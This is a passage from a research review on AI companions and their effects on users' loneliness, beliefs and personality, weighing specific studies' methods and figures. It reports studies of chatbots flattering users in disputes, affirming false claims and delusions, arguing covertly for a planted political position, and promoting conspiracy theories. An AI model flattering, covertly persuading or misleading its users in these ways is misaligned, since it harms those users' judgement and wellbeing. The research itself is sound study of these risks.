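Noise in the answers could produce the same pattern. As with chatting time in Fang and colleagues' trial, adjusting for an imperfect measure of loneliness can leave a false effect of chatbot use, and the noisier the measure, the larger the false effect. If true loneliness and chatbot use correlate at .3, the false effect is about 0.11 standard deviations for a single question with a retest correlation of .5, but about 0.04 for a broader measure with a retest correlation of .85, which is much harder to detect.

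Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each person with their own average over the year. Folk and Dunn describe increases in use and loneliness, which suggests they made this kind of comparison. But the comparison removes only lasting differences between people, so a period of low mood that continues from one survey to the next can still distort the results.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. People didn't use chatbots more after such events, so the events probably don't explain why chatbot use predicted isolation, though a slowly worsening depression still might.

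The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they had not committed to one analysis in advance. The finding that suggests harm appeared on only one of the two measures. Fewer than half of the participants answered all four surveys, and those who became very lonely may have been more likely to stop responding.

Research on internet use gives another reason for caution. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) describes six surveys of 753 Finnish adults. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual for them, they also felt lonelier, but neither problematic use nor loneliness predicted the other six or twelve months later. Either one affects the other but the effect fades within a few months, or something else causes both.

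If both of Folk and Dunn's links are real, loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other, but not necessarily in a downward spiral. If each link had a strength of 0.1, a rise of one standard deviation in loneliness would increase chatbot use by 0.1 standard deviations four months later, which would increase loneliness by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations after eight months. Across the sample, social chatbot use stayed about level during the year.

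### Reddit posts before and after Replika

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified users of the companion app Replika by phrases such as "my Replika" in a forum about the app. They then compared what these users wrote on the discussion site Reddit in the year before their first post in a Replika forum with what they wrote in the year after.

Yuan and colleagues did the same for three comparison groups. One had posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, another in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third had not posted about AI. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often they had posted, which words they had used and how much of their earlier writing suggested loneliness, depression or similar problems. They then matched people with similar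 estimates, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

They then calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

This calculation cancels out the effect of anything that influences everyone on Reddit equally, such as an election. The figures below appear to be percentage points, so 0.58 means about six more posts in every thousand.

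| Language suggesting | Compared with users of ChatGPT and similar | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |

Other changes may be healthier. Replika users' language became more focused on other people relative to all three comparison groups. Their scores for grief-related language also rose relative to both groups of AI users, but not relative to people who hadn't posted about AI. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a companion may help people put difficult feelings into words.

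According to the paper's table, loneliness language hardly changed among the Replika users but fell in all three comparison groups. That fall accounts for most of the difference between the Replika users and the others, so the results on loneliness look worse than they are.

Matching can cause such a fall through regression to the mean. Suppose future Replika users typically write about loneliness in 2 of every 100 posts a year, and other people in 1 of every 100. To match a typical Replika user, the researchers need someone from the other group who also wrote 2, and that person was probably having an unusually lonely year. The next year, the match falls back towards 1 while the Replika user stays at 2, so Replika seems to have done harm although it changed nothing. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but this check wouldn't reveal the problem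 because the matches fall back only afterwards.

The subject of the posts also changed. The researchers collected everything people wrote on Reddit, so the second year presumably includes posts in Replika forums, where people discuss love, loneliness and their chatbots, while the first year can't include any. Some people may have joined a forum to mourn the version of Replika that disappeared in February 2023, in which case their grief came from losing the chatbot rather than from using it.

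What people write is also an uncertain guide to how they feel. The program used to detect loneliness was trained on posts from a forum for lonely people, and it relies on words and short phrases. It may flag a man who writes that Replika got him through a lonely winter as readily as one who is lonely now. Other users may become lonelier and stop posting, or feel no different but write more openly because talking to a chatbot has made that easier.

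Unlike people answering questionnaires, Reddit users wrote their posts at the time and for their own reasons, so they didn't have to remember how they felt months ago and weren't trying to please a researcher. A rise in language about suicide therefore deserves attention, though it can't show that more people were in danger. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their measures to diagnose anyone.

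The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, whose accounts show that a chatbot could affect people's social lives in opposite ways. One man practiced a conversation with a friend on a chatbot character who resembled her. Another participant no longer saw much need for friends, and said they tried to put human contact first but ended up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the effects depend heavily on context.

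### Users who confide in a chatbot and have few friends

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats, for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). They surveyed each user only once, so they didn't measure change. Their results can show which users feel worse, but not whether the chatbot caused this.

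12% of the participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, though 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who named companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than others who used chatbots equally intensively. The paper reports this figure as standardised, but its other results imply that it is in points on the questionnaire's scale. The confidence interval suggests that scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which would make the standardised difference d = 0.37.

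The size of the difference depends on what the analysis adjusts for. The difference was only 0.22 points when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how many people users were close to instead of how intensively they used chatbots.

Confiding in a chatbot went with lower well-being only among people who used it mainly for company. For other users, each standard deviation of self-disclosure went with 0.08 points more well-being. For companionship users, the figure was

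0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 points

This pattern differs from confiding in other people, which usually goes with feeling better. But people in distress also have more to confide. When users disclosed a lot, emotional distress was the most common theme, and 18% of these conversations touched on suicidal thoughts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low well-being may come first. The pattern was also not statistically significant when they used people's descriptions of their chatbot to identify companionship users.

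Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, and they confided more. But the researchers found no sign that companionship use was better or worse for them than for other users. The estimated difference was 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.28. The paper reports a test that puts the difference within 0.10 of zero, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide interval.

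The university's own account, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), claims more than this. It reports that intense use by people with small social networks went with poor well-being. The paper's figures on intensity suggest the opposite. For a user with a network of average size, each standard deviation of intensity went with about 0.25 points more well-being. For a user whose network was one standard deviation smaller, it went with

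0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 points

People with few close ties felt worse overall, but the heavier users among them tended to feel better than the lighter ones. This doesn't show that heavy use helps, because the intensity score includes how proud people are of using chatbots, and people who are content with life may be prouder of most things they do.

### What users bring to a new chatbot

Some of a companion's apparent influence may come from its user's existing expectations. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited 110 users of Replika or Character.AI and had them talk to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on the same scales, mostly from 1 to 7, that they had used for their own companions. The table shows how much higher they rated their own companions.

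| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Attachment to it | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Like being with a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Strength of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The gap between people's views of the new chatbot and their views of their own companion grew by the second week. It then shrank, but by the fourth week it was only back to roughly its starting size. Hwang and colleagues conclude that views of the new chatbot began to approach views of the companion in the third week. The gap may have grown because people first rated the new chatbot much as they would have rated any companion, and noticed its limits the second time. Dropout may explain part of the later narrowing, since only 84 people were left in the fourth week and, as the researchers acknowledge, less engaged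 people were more likely to leave.

Hwang and colleagues didn't measure users' traits or general mood, so the study can't show whether the users themselves changed. But from the first week, people who saw their own companion as a friend tended to see the plain chatbot as one too. A strong attachment to Replika may therefore depend as much on the user as on Replika. This fits Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which people who already used AI heavily were sadder when the conversations ended but didn't react more strongly to a warm chatbot.

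### Self-expansion

Self-expansion is psychologists' term for a relationship enlarging someone's sense of who they are, for example because a partner's skills and outlook come to feel partly their own. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) applied the idea to 467 American and British adults who used AI socially and had had their AI companion for 19 months on average. Participants showed how close they felt to it by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. The researchers combined these choices with other ratings, such as how useful participants found the AI and whether they thought it could feel anything, and sorted people into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond.

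People in the groups that felt closer to the AI also valued it more for practical purposes. Users could feel very close to an AI without believing that it had a mind.

The closer groups were much more likely to say that the AI met their need for connection, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. The first result is partly circular, because people who feel close to an AI will naturally say that it gives them closeness. Loneliness is a better test, and the small difference gives little reason to think that a close bond with an AI makes up for a lack of human company.

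Despite the title, the researchers could not observe expansion, since each participant answered only once. Overlapping circles also don't show self-concept alignment, because someone may feel that ChatGPT has become part of how they think and still describe their own personality as they did two years ago.

### What a year of real use adds to a month of random assignment

Folk and Dunn's result on isolation is consistent with the French and American trials, in which AI use made people slightly lonelier. The agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible, because the surveys and the trials have different weaknesses. Yuan's and Zhang's results add less support, because lonely people's greater use of chatbots could have skewed them and Folk and Dunn's result in the same direction.

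The evidence for a link from loneliness to chatbot use is stronger. Folk and Dunn found this link with both of their measures, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, users with few close ties were more likely to seek company from a chatbot. Simply comparing users with non-users will therefore make AI companions look more harmful than they are.

The longer surveys also help with a question that the trials leave open, which is whether a small harm keeps growing. If a month of daily chats raised loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations and every further month added as much, the total after a year would be

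12 × 0.05 = 0.6 standard deviations

Folk and Dunn would probably have detected a change of that size even in their more stable measure of social connection, but they found no significant decline in it. This gives limited support to the one-year forecast's assumption that change levels off. Many of their social users may have asked for advice only occasionally, and someone who confides in a companion every evening could be affected more.

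None of these researchers tracked the Big Five traits, so there is still no evidence from a year of real use on whether AI companions change personality.

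## Beliefs: persuasion, agreement and delusion

Beliefs can change much faster than personality traits, and researchers have measured these changes in experiments with tens of thousands of people. An AI companion can argue for a view its user doesn't hold or agree with one the user already has. Most experiments with long follow-ups are about argument, but agreement is probably more common in conversations with a companion and may change beliefs in ways that are harder to see.

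### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiment on AI persuasion used GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now several generations old. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model condensed each answer into a short statement, and participants rated how true it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with the model, which tried to talk them out of the theory by answering their evidence. The others chatted with it about something unrelated.

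In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among the others, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The researchers questioned the first study's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant fading. The 95% confidence interval allows for a rebound of at most about 2.3 points by two months, so at least 85% of the effect had probably lasted.

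In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, which it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset, and that the analysis had applied the screening rules inconsistently. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and they still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The finding therefore looks sound, although the figures in the original paper may be slightly off.

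AI can also strengthen false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, though a later correction reversed the rise in belief. People also trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

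### How quickly political opinions drift back

Changes in political opinion seem to fade faster than reductions in belief in a conspiracy theory. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 76,977 British adults in which language models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than a 200-word message did, which was 41% more. These figures imply an effect of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

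In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters, and questioned 2,782 of the listeners again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

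Opinions can't have drifted back at a constant rate. If 40% of a shift is left after one month and the same fraction survives each further month, the share left after ten months would be

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

That is far less than 14%. Most of the shift seems to disappear within weeks, but a small part lasts much longer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, and the 1.9-point estimate could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 3.3.

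Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because the AI answered each believer's own evidence, and few people come across new evidence for their theory in the next two months. Voters, by contrast, keep hearing the other side's arguments in the news. Changes in moral judgements may also last for a while. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects after 14 to 16 days, but only 47 people, most in their early twenties, answered the follow-up.

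The AI seems to have been more persuasive than debaters because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made only about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of .05).

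An AI companion rarely makes 37 claims in a conversation, so it should usually be less persuasive than these models. Having information about its user may not make it much more persuasive, since giving the model such information in the 2025 experiments added only 0.43 points to its effect. However, the participants were talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, and people may give more weight to the opinions of one they have confided in for months.

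### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in passing

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a familiar chatbot could persuade people. They built a general assistant and had American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The researchers didn't tell users that they had instructed it to do this.

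Users' attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. Another group used the ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. The instruction increased the share of users who met the chatbot's argument at least once by 51 percentage points. The effect on those users was therefore about

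0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity doesn't fully explain the difference. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The effect didn't build up either, staying close to zero across seven weekly surveys with no clear upward trend. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views didn't shift further than the others' did. This may be because repeating a brief remark gives people little new information. Part of each shift may also have faded before the next. Users with an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey had moved by 0.099 standard deviations, compared with 0.059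 for those with one in the seven days before it. These users weren't randomly selected, so the difference is only weak evidence of fading.

The chatbot was more persuasive when the researchers set the topic. In a side experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with it. A version that presented social media favourably moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more than a balanced version did. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 standard deviations.

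| Experiment | Belief | Effect soon after | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 16.8 points | No detectable fading after two months | Probably at least 85% |
| Velez and colleagues, side experiment | Attitude to social media | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD after three weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | About 10 points | About 4 points after a month | 36% to 42% |
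| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months | 14% |

Velez and colleagues' result is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily shift political views in passing, but weaker evidence about the beliefs that matter most in conversations with a companion. Users rarely bring up basic income unprompted, but they may talk every evening about an unfair boss, a difficult mother or whether they are a good friend. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who talked to warm chatbots became somewhat more inclined to think that AI is conscious, which suggests that beliefs more closely related to the conversation can shift within a month.

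Repeated open argument might have a larger effect than repeated hints. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset could help test this, as its participants discussed the same topic, such as climate change or anxiety about maths, with the same model in each of four weeks.

### What people become surer of when an AI agrees

Someone who complains about a friend to a chatbot will often hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

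Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds of messages. They randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic version, which tended to endorse what the person had done, or one that did not. Afterwards, on scales from 1 to 7, the sycophantic group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The confidence intervals suggest effect sizes (d) of about 0.6 and 0.26.

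Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from flattery. The sycophantic version may have made people surer of themselves, or the other version may have made them less sure. The sycophantic version was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their view, which suggests people partly missed a perspective they would otherwise have heard. People also gave their ratings straight after the chat, before they had time to calm down or hear from the other person.

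Participants rated the sycophantic version's answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions, but the researchers did not observe whether they did.

People also prefer a chatbot that shares their opinions on public questions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, 1,000 British adults spent three to five minutes talking with a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against a proposal, such as higher taxes for the rich. The more people favoured the proposal, the more they trusted a chatbot that supported it (a correlation of .29) and the less they trusted one that opposed it (−.24). They also found the chatbot warmer, more competent and more persuasive when it shared their view.

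Yet their opinions changed more after they talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them. Regression to the mean explains at least some of this. People who strongly oppose a proposal at first tend to give a milder answer the second time anyway, and the study counts that as persuasion if the chatbot favoured the proposal. But people also moved towards their chatbot's position by an average of about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Regression can't explain this, because the researchers chose each chatbot's position at random. So a chatbot can change people's opinions even when they don't find it very persuasive.

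### How users could end up with a companion that confirms their views

If people trust and enjoy a chatbot more when it agrees with them, they may keep it for longer. Here is an invented example. A thousand people start using a companion that usually agrees with them, and another thousand start using one that often disagrees. Each week, 5% of the remaining users give up the agreeable companion and 10% give up the other one. After 26 weeks, the numbers left are

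agreeable: 1,000 × 0.95²⁶ ≈ 264

disagreeing: 1,000 × 0.90²⁶ ≈ 65

Four out of five remaining users now have a companion that agrees with them, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of long-term users would find that they and their companions think alike. Couples, similarly, already share political attitudes when researchers first question them. Selection could explain the similarity in both cases.

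Users can also make a companion more agreeable by customising its personality or rephrasing a question until they get the answer they want. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little reason to discourage sycophancy if it keeps people coming back, and that training on users' ratings can increase it. Users could therefore end up with a sycophantic companion without seeking one.

A companion that always agrees can do harm by leaving a mistaken belief unchanged, just as one that mirrors a pessimist can leave the pessimism unchanged. A man who wrongly believes that his brother cheated him over an inheritance may be just as convinced a year later because his chatbot sympathises whenever he brings it up, while a friend might have talked him out of it.

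### When agreement makes a belief stronger

Simple agreement gives someone little reason to adopt a more extreme view, though it may make them more confident in the one they have. A view should become more extreme if the AI goes further than its user. Let b be how strongly someone leans towards a view, and suppose the AI expresses that view g times as strongly. If the user then moves a fraction k of the way towards the AI, the new leaning is

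b + k × (g × b − b) = b × (1 + k × (g − 1))

If the AI repeats the user's view at the same strength (g = 1), the user's leaning doesn't change. If the AI exaggerates the view by half (g = 1.5) and the user moves a tenth of the way toward the AI's version each time (k = 0.1), each conversation makes the leaning 5% stronger. After 12 conversations it is 1.8 times as strong. If the AI tones the view down by half (g = 0.5), the leaning falls to about 54% of its original strength after 12 conversations.

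*How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a feedback loop found in experiments with 1,401 people. Biased human judgements can make an AI biased, and people who then interact with it become more biased themselves. Their bias grew more than when people interacted with other people.

This seems to be partly because people expect AI to be accurate. When the researchers told participants that the AI's judgements came from a person, the participants were less influenced by them, according to The Debrief. Glickman told The Debrief that accurate AI improved people's judgements, so the loop can also help users.

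These experiments tested perceptual, emotional and social judgements, which people probably revise more readily than long-held convictions. A companion would also usually pick up its bias by adapting to one user's messages, whereas the AI in the experiments learned from many people's judgements. The experiments show that such a loop is possible, but not how often one develops between a user and a companion.

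### Delusions during long chats

A delusion is a false belief held with great conviction despite clear evidence against it. It is a common symptom of psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. Many of the conspiracy believers in Costello and colleagues' study became less certain within minutes once a chatbot answered their evidence, but people with delusions do not usually react this way. Experiments on ordinary false beliefs like these are therefore a poor guide to the risk of delusions.

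Most of the public evidence about delusions comes from individual cases. A well-documented case can establish that someone became deluded while using a chatbot heavily, and the transcripts may show that the chatbot endorsed the delusion or discouraged the person from seeking help. This would show that the chatbot responded dangerously, but not that the person would have stayed well without it.

With so many users, some cases will occur by coincidence. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, which is roughly the usual rate, and that chatbots have no effect on it. Among 100 million users, there would still be

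100,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 25,000 first episodes a year

If one in a hundred of these people discussed their delusions at length with a chatbot, there would be 250 alarming transcripts a year. We could therefore see dozens of reported cases even if chatbots had no effect on delusions. But most cases probably never become public, so the small number of reports doesn't rule out a real effect.

Companies can count possible cases more systematically because they have the conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. But possible signs are not a diagnosis, and automatic detection is unreliable for anything so rare. If the true share were 0.02% and the system wrongly flagged another 0.05% of users, the result would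 also be 0.07%. The estimate also doesn't show how many of these people were already ill before they started using ChatGPT.

Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots can help to bring on mental illness and sustain it, because a chatbot's tendencies and its user's biases reinforce each other. For example, someone who suspects that their neighbours are spying on them looks for confirmation, and a chatbot that tends to agree and adapt provides it. As the suspicion grows, the person feels closer to the chatbot and sees less of other people who might question the belief. They expect this mainly in vulnerable users, and think it can lead to psychiatric symptoms in extreme cases.

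There is some evidence for the first step, since chatbots do sometimes give in to pressure. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which seven models affirmed a repeated false statement in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. These shares sound small, but a long chat contains many responses. If each response were independent of the others, the chance of at least one affirmation in 30 would be

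- Most resistant model: 1 − 0.9992³⁰ ≈ 2%
- Least resistant model: 1 − 0.877³⁰ ≈ 98%

Someone looking for confirmation may remember the one response that gave it and ignore the other 29. But the test used false statements in general, and a model might be more careful with a user who seems unwell.

The opposite view is that illness draws people to chatbots. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and have urgent ideas in the middle of the night that nobody wants to hear. A chatbot will reply at any hour. People with delusions have also long built them around the technology of their time, such as radio and television, so a delusion about a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Folk and Dunn found that lonelier people later used chatbots more, which fits this view, although they studied loneliness rather than psychosis.

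Both views can be true of the same person. An illness might begin for other reasons and lead to long nights of chatting, and the chatbot's agreement might then strengthen the delusion or delay treatment. The order of events could help tell the two apart, but psychosis often develops gradually, and heavy use may begin during the same weeks as the first symptoms.

Trials of the size run so far can't settle the question. At the rate assumed above, a month-long trial with 2,028 people, like Kirk and colleagues', would expect

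2,028 × (25 / 100,000) / 12 ≈ 0.04 first episodes

Even if chatbots made psychosis ten times as common, such a trial would most likely see no case at all.

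## How a study could detect lasting change

*A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (Pi and Hunter, 2026) reviews 17 studies that followed users of AI companions over time. Most of the researchers called their work longitudinal, but none defined the term. Few tracked how users changed during the study instead of only comparing them before and after it.

A study needs at least three measurements to show how a change develops. If users' average loneliness rises by 0.1 standard deviations in a year, it may have risen in the first month and then stayed level, or it may have risen slightly every month. Without measurements in between, researchers can't tell whether a second year would make users lonelier.

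In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. But intensive use in the first survey didn't directly predict well-being a year later, after the researchers accounted for starting well-being and later use. The main finding therefore depends on chatbot use, social contact and well-being that people reported in the same survey, and some may have chatted more because they felt worse. The researchers recommend that future studies use three or more surveys, frequent sampling or continuous usage logs.

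### What researchers have measured

The table shows the longest follow-up for each outcome among the studies of chatbot users discussed so far, leaving out coaching apps.

| Outcome | Longest follow-up | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 12 months, four surveys (Folk and Dunn) | No |
| General well-being | 12 months, two surveys (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
| Political opinions | Eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | Yes |
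| Attachment to the chatbot | Four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | Four weeks (Fang and colleagues) | Yes |
| Self-described traits | One conversation (Li and colleagues) | Only of the topic |
| Traits as friends or family see them | None | |
| Everyday behaviour that reflects traits | None | |

The largest gap is in measuring personality change. Fang and colleagues gave their participants a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, but only to see whether personality influenced the outcomes. They could have tested for change by repeating the questionnaire after four weeks, which would have taken each person about a minute.

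### Two AIs with opposite personalities

Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4o had pulled users towards its own personality or had just left them with a kinder view of themselves. Researchers could separate the two by building two AIs with opposite profiles and assigning people to them at random. One might be outgoing and spontaneous, the other quiet and orderly. Each explanation then predicts a different pattern:

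| Explanation | Users of the outgoing, spontaneous AI | Users of the quiet, orderly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | More outgoing, less organised | Less outgoing, more organised |
| Kinder self-descriptions | More outgoing, more organised | More outgoing, more organised |
| Less practice with people | Less outgoing | Less outgoing |

A third group would have no companion. It would show how much people change anyway, including from answering the same questions repeatedly. Everyone in the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues had a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether changes in, for example, people's willingness to ask other people for advice would have happened without one.

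With these three groups, researchers can calculate two separate effects on a trait:

pull towards the AI = (change with outgoing AI − change with quiet AI) / 2

general effect of chatting = average change with the two AIs − change without an AI

Suppose extraversion rises by 0.08 standard deviations with the outgoing AI, falls by 0.04 with the quiet one and stays the same without an AI. The pull is then 0.06 and the general effect is 0.02. The first formula assumes both AIs pull equally hard, which may not be true if people find the quiet one dull and use it less.

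The no-chat group will be hard to maintain for a year. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to give up AI for two weeks, only 81% of those who finished complied fully, despite the blocked websites and the bonus. A longer trial could let the group use AI for work and ask them only not to confide in it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week precedent in which students with a wellness-oriented companion improved in well-being relative to students without the app.

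Each person in a fourth group would text with another participant, also assigned at random. This would show whether an AI changes people more or less than a human companion does. Other differences between the human and AI partners could distort the comparison. In the student trial that UBC News describes, the human partners had met face to face, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out. In a fairer test, human partners would communicate only by text, and the AI would have a memory of past conversations. The human partners' personalities would vary, so researchers would use each partner's starting score to predict the other's later score, as in the roommate studies.

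### Keeping the AI's personality fixed

Researchers could set the two profiles with written instructions or steering vectors. They would also need to check that the profiles last, because Xing and colleagues found that chatbots' personalities shift in response to their users. Every month, people who don't know which AI they are reading could rate samples of its messages. The chatbot's own questionnaire answers wouldn't be enough. Gregory Serapio-García, quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively when it carries out a task.

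The AIs should also be equally warm, helpful and ready to disagree. Otherwise a difference between the groups might come from flattery rather than from the trait the researchers meant to test.

Using a commercial product would make all this harder, because the company could change it partway through. Zhang and colleagues couldn't find out whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation rules during their study. *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships* (2024) calls for long studies with AI tools that researchers can customise, and for more data on behaviour. But a chatbot built for research may be less appealing than a commercial one, and people who find it boring will stop using it.

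### Measuring traits, mood and beliefs

For self-reports, the 60-item questionnaire used in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* would be a better choice than a ten-item one. It separately measures narrower parts of each trait, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion, which changed by very different amounts in the PEACH coaching trial. The *Effects* study also gave the questionnaire to the model, so that its scores could be compared with the participants' scores.

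Two people who know each participant well, such as a sister and a colleague, could also rate the participant on the questionnaire. They shouldn't know which AI the participant uses. Their ratings would help show whether the participant's personality has changed or only the way the participant describes it.

Researchers can also check for changes in behaviour. With participants' permission, they can use phones to record how many people someone calls or how often they leave home in the evening. How punctually participants answer surveys also gives some indication of their conscientiousness. These are all indirect measures of personality traits, since a man who starts going out every evening may have become more sociable or may have a new dog to walk.

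Mood needs much more frequent measurement, because relief after a chat can hide a slow decline. Participants could rate their mood at five random times a day for one week every three months, and the app could record how long it had been since their last chat. Suppose one person's mood varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the ratings were independent, the average of 35 would have an error of only

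15 / √35 ≈ 2.5 points

The real error would be somewhat larger, because moods a few hours apart tend to be similar.

For beliefs, researchers could draw up a list of everyday questions, such as whether it is better to confront a friend or let a slight pass. For each user, a computer would randomly pick half of the questions for the AI to bring up and choose which side it should favour. The effect of the AI's argument is then

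shift on discussed topics − shift on topics left alone

If a user becomes more confident about everything, both shifts will include that change, and subtracting one from the other will remove it. But the subtraction would also remove any real influence that spread from one topic to others, so researchers should report the two shifts separately as well.

### A year with the AI, then several months without it

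Participants would answer the trait questionnaire twice before they started using their AI companion and again one, three, six, nine and twelve months afterward. The early follow-ups would show whether change levels off after a few months, as it did in therapy, and the later ones would show whether it starts again.

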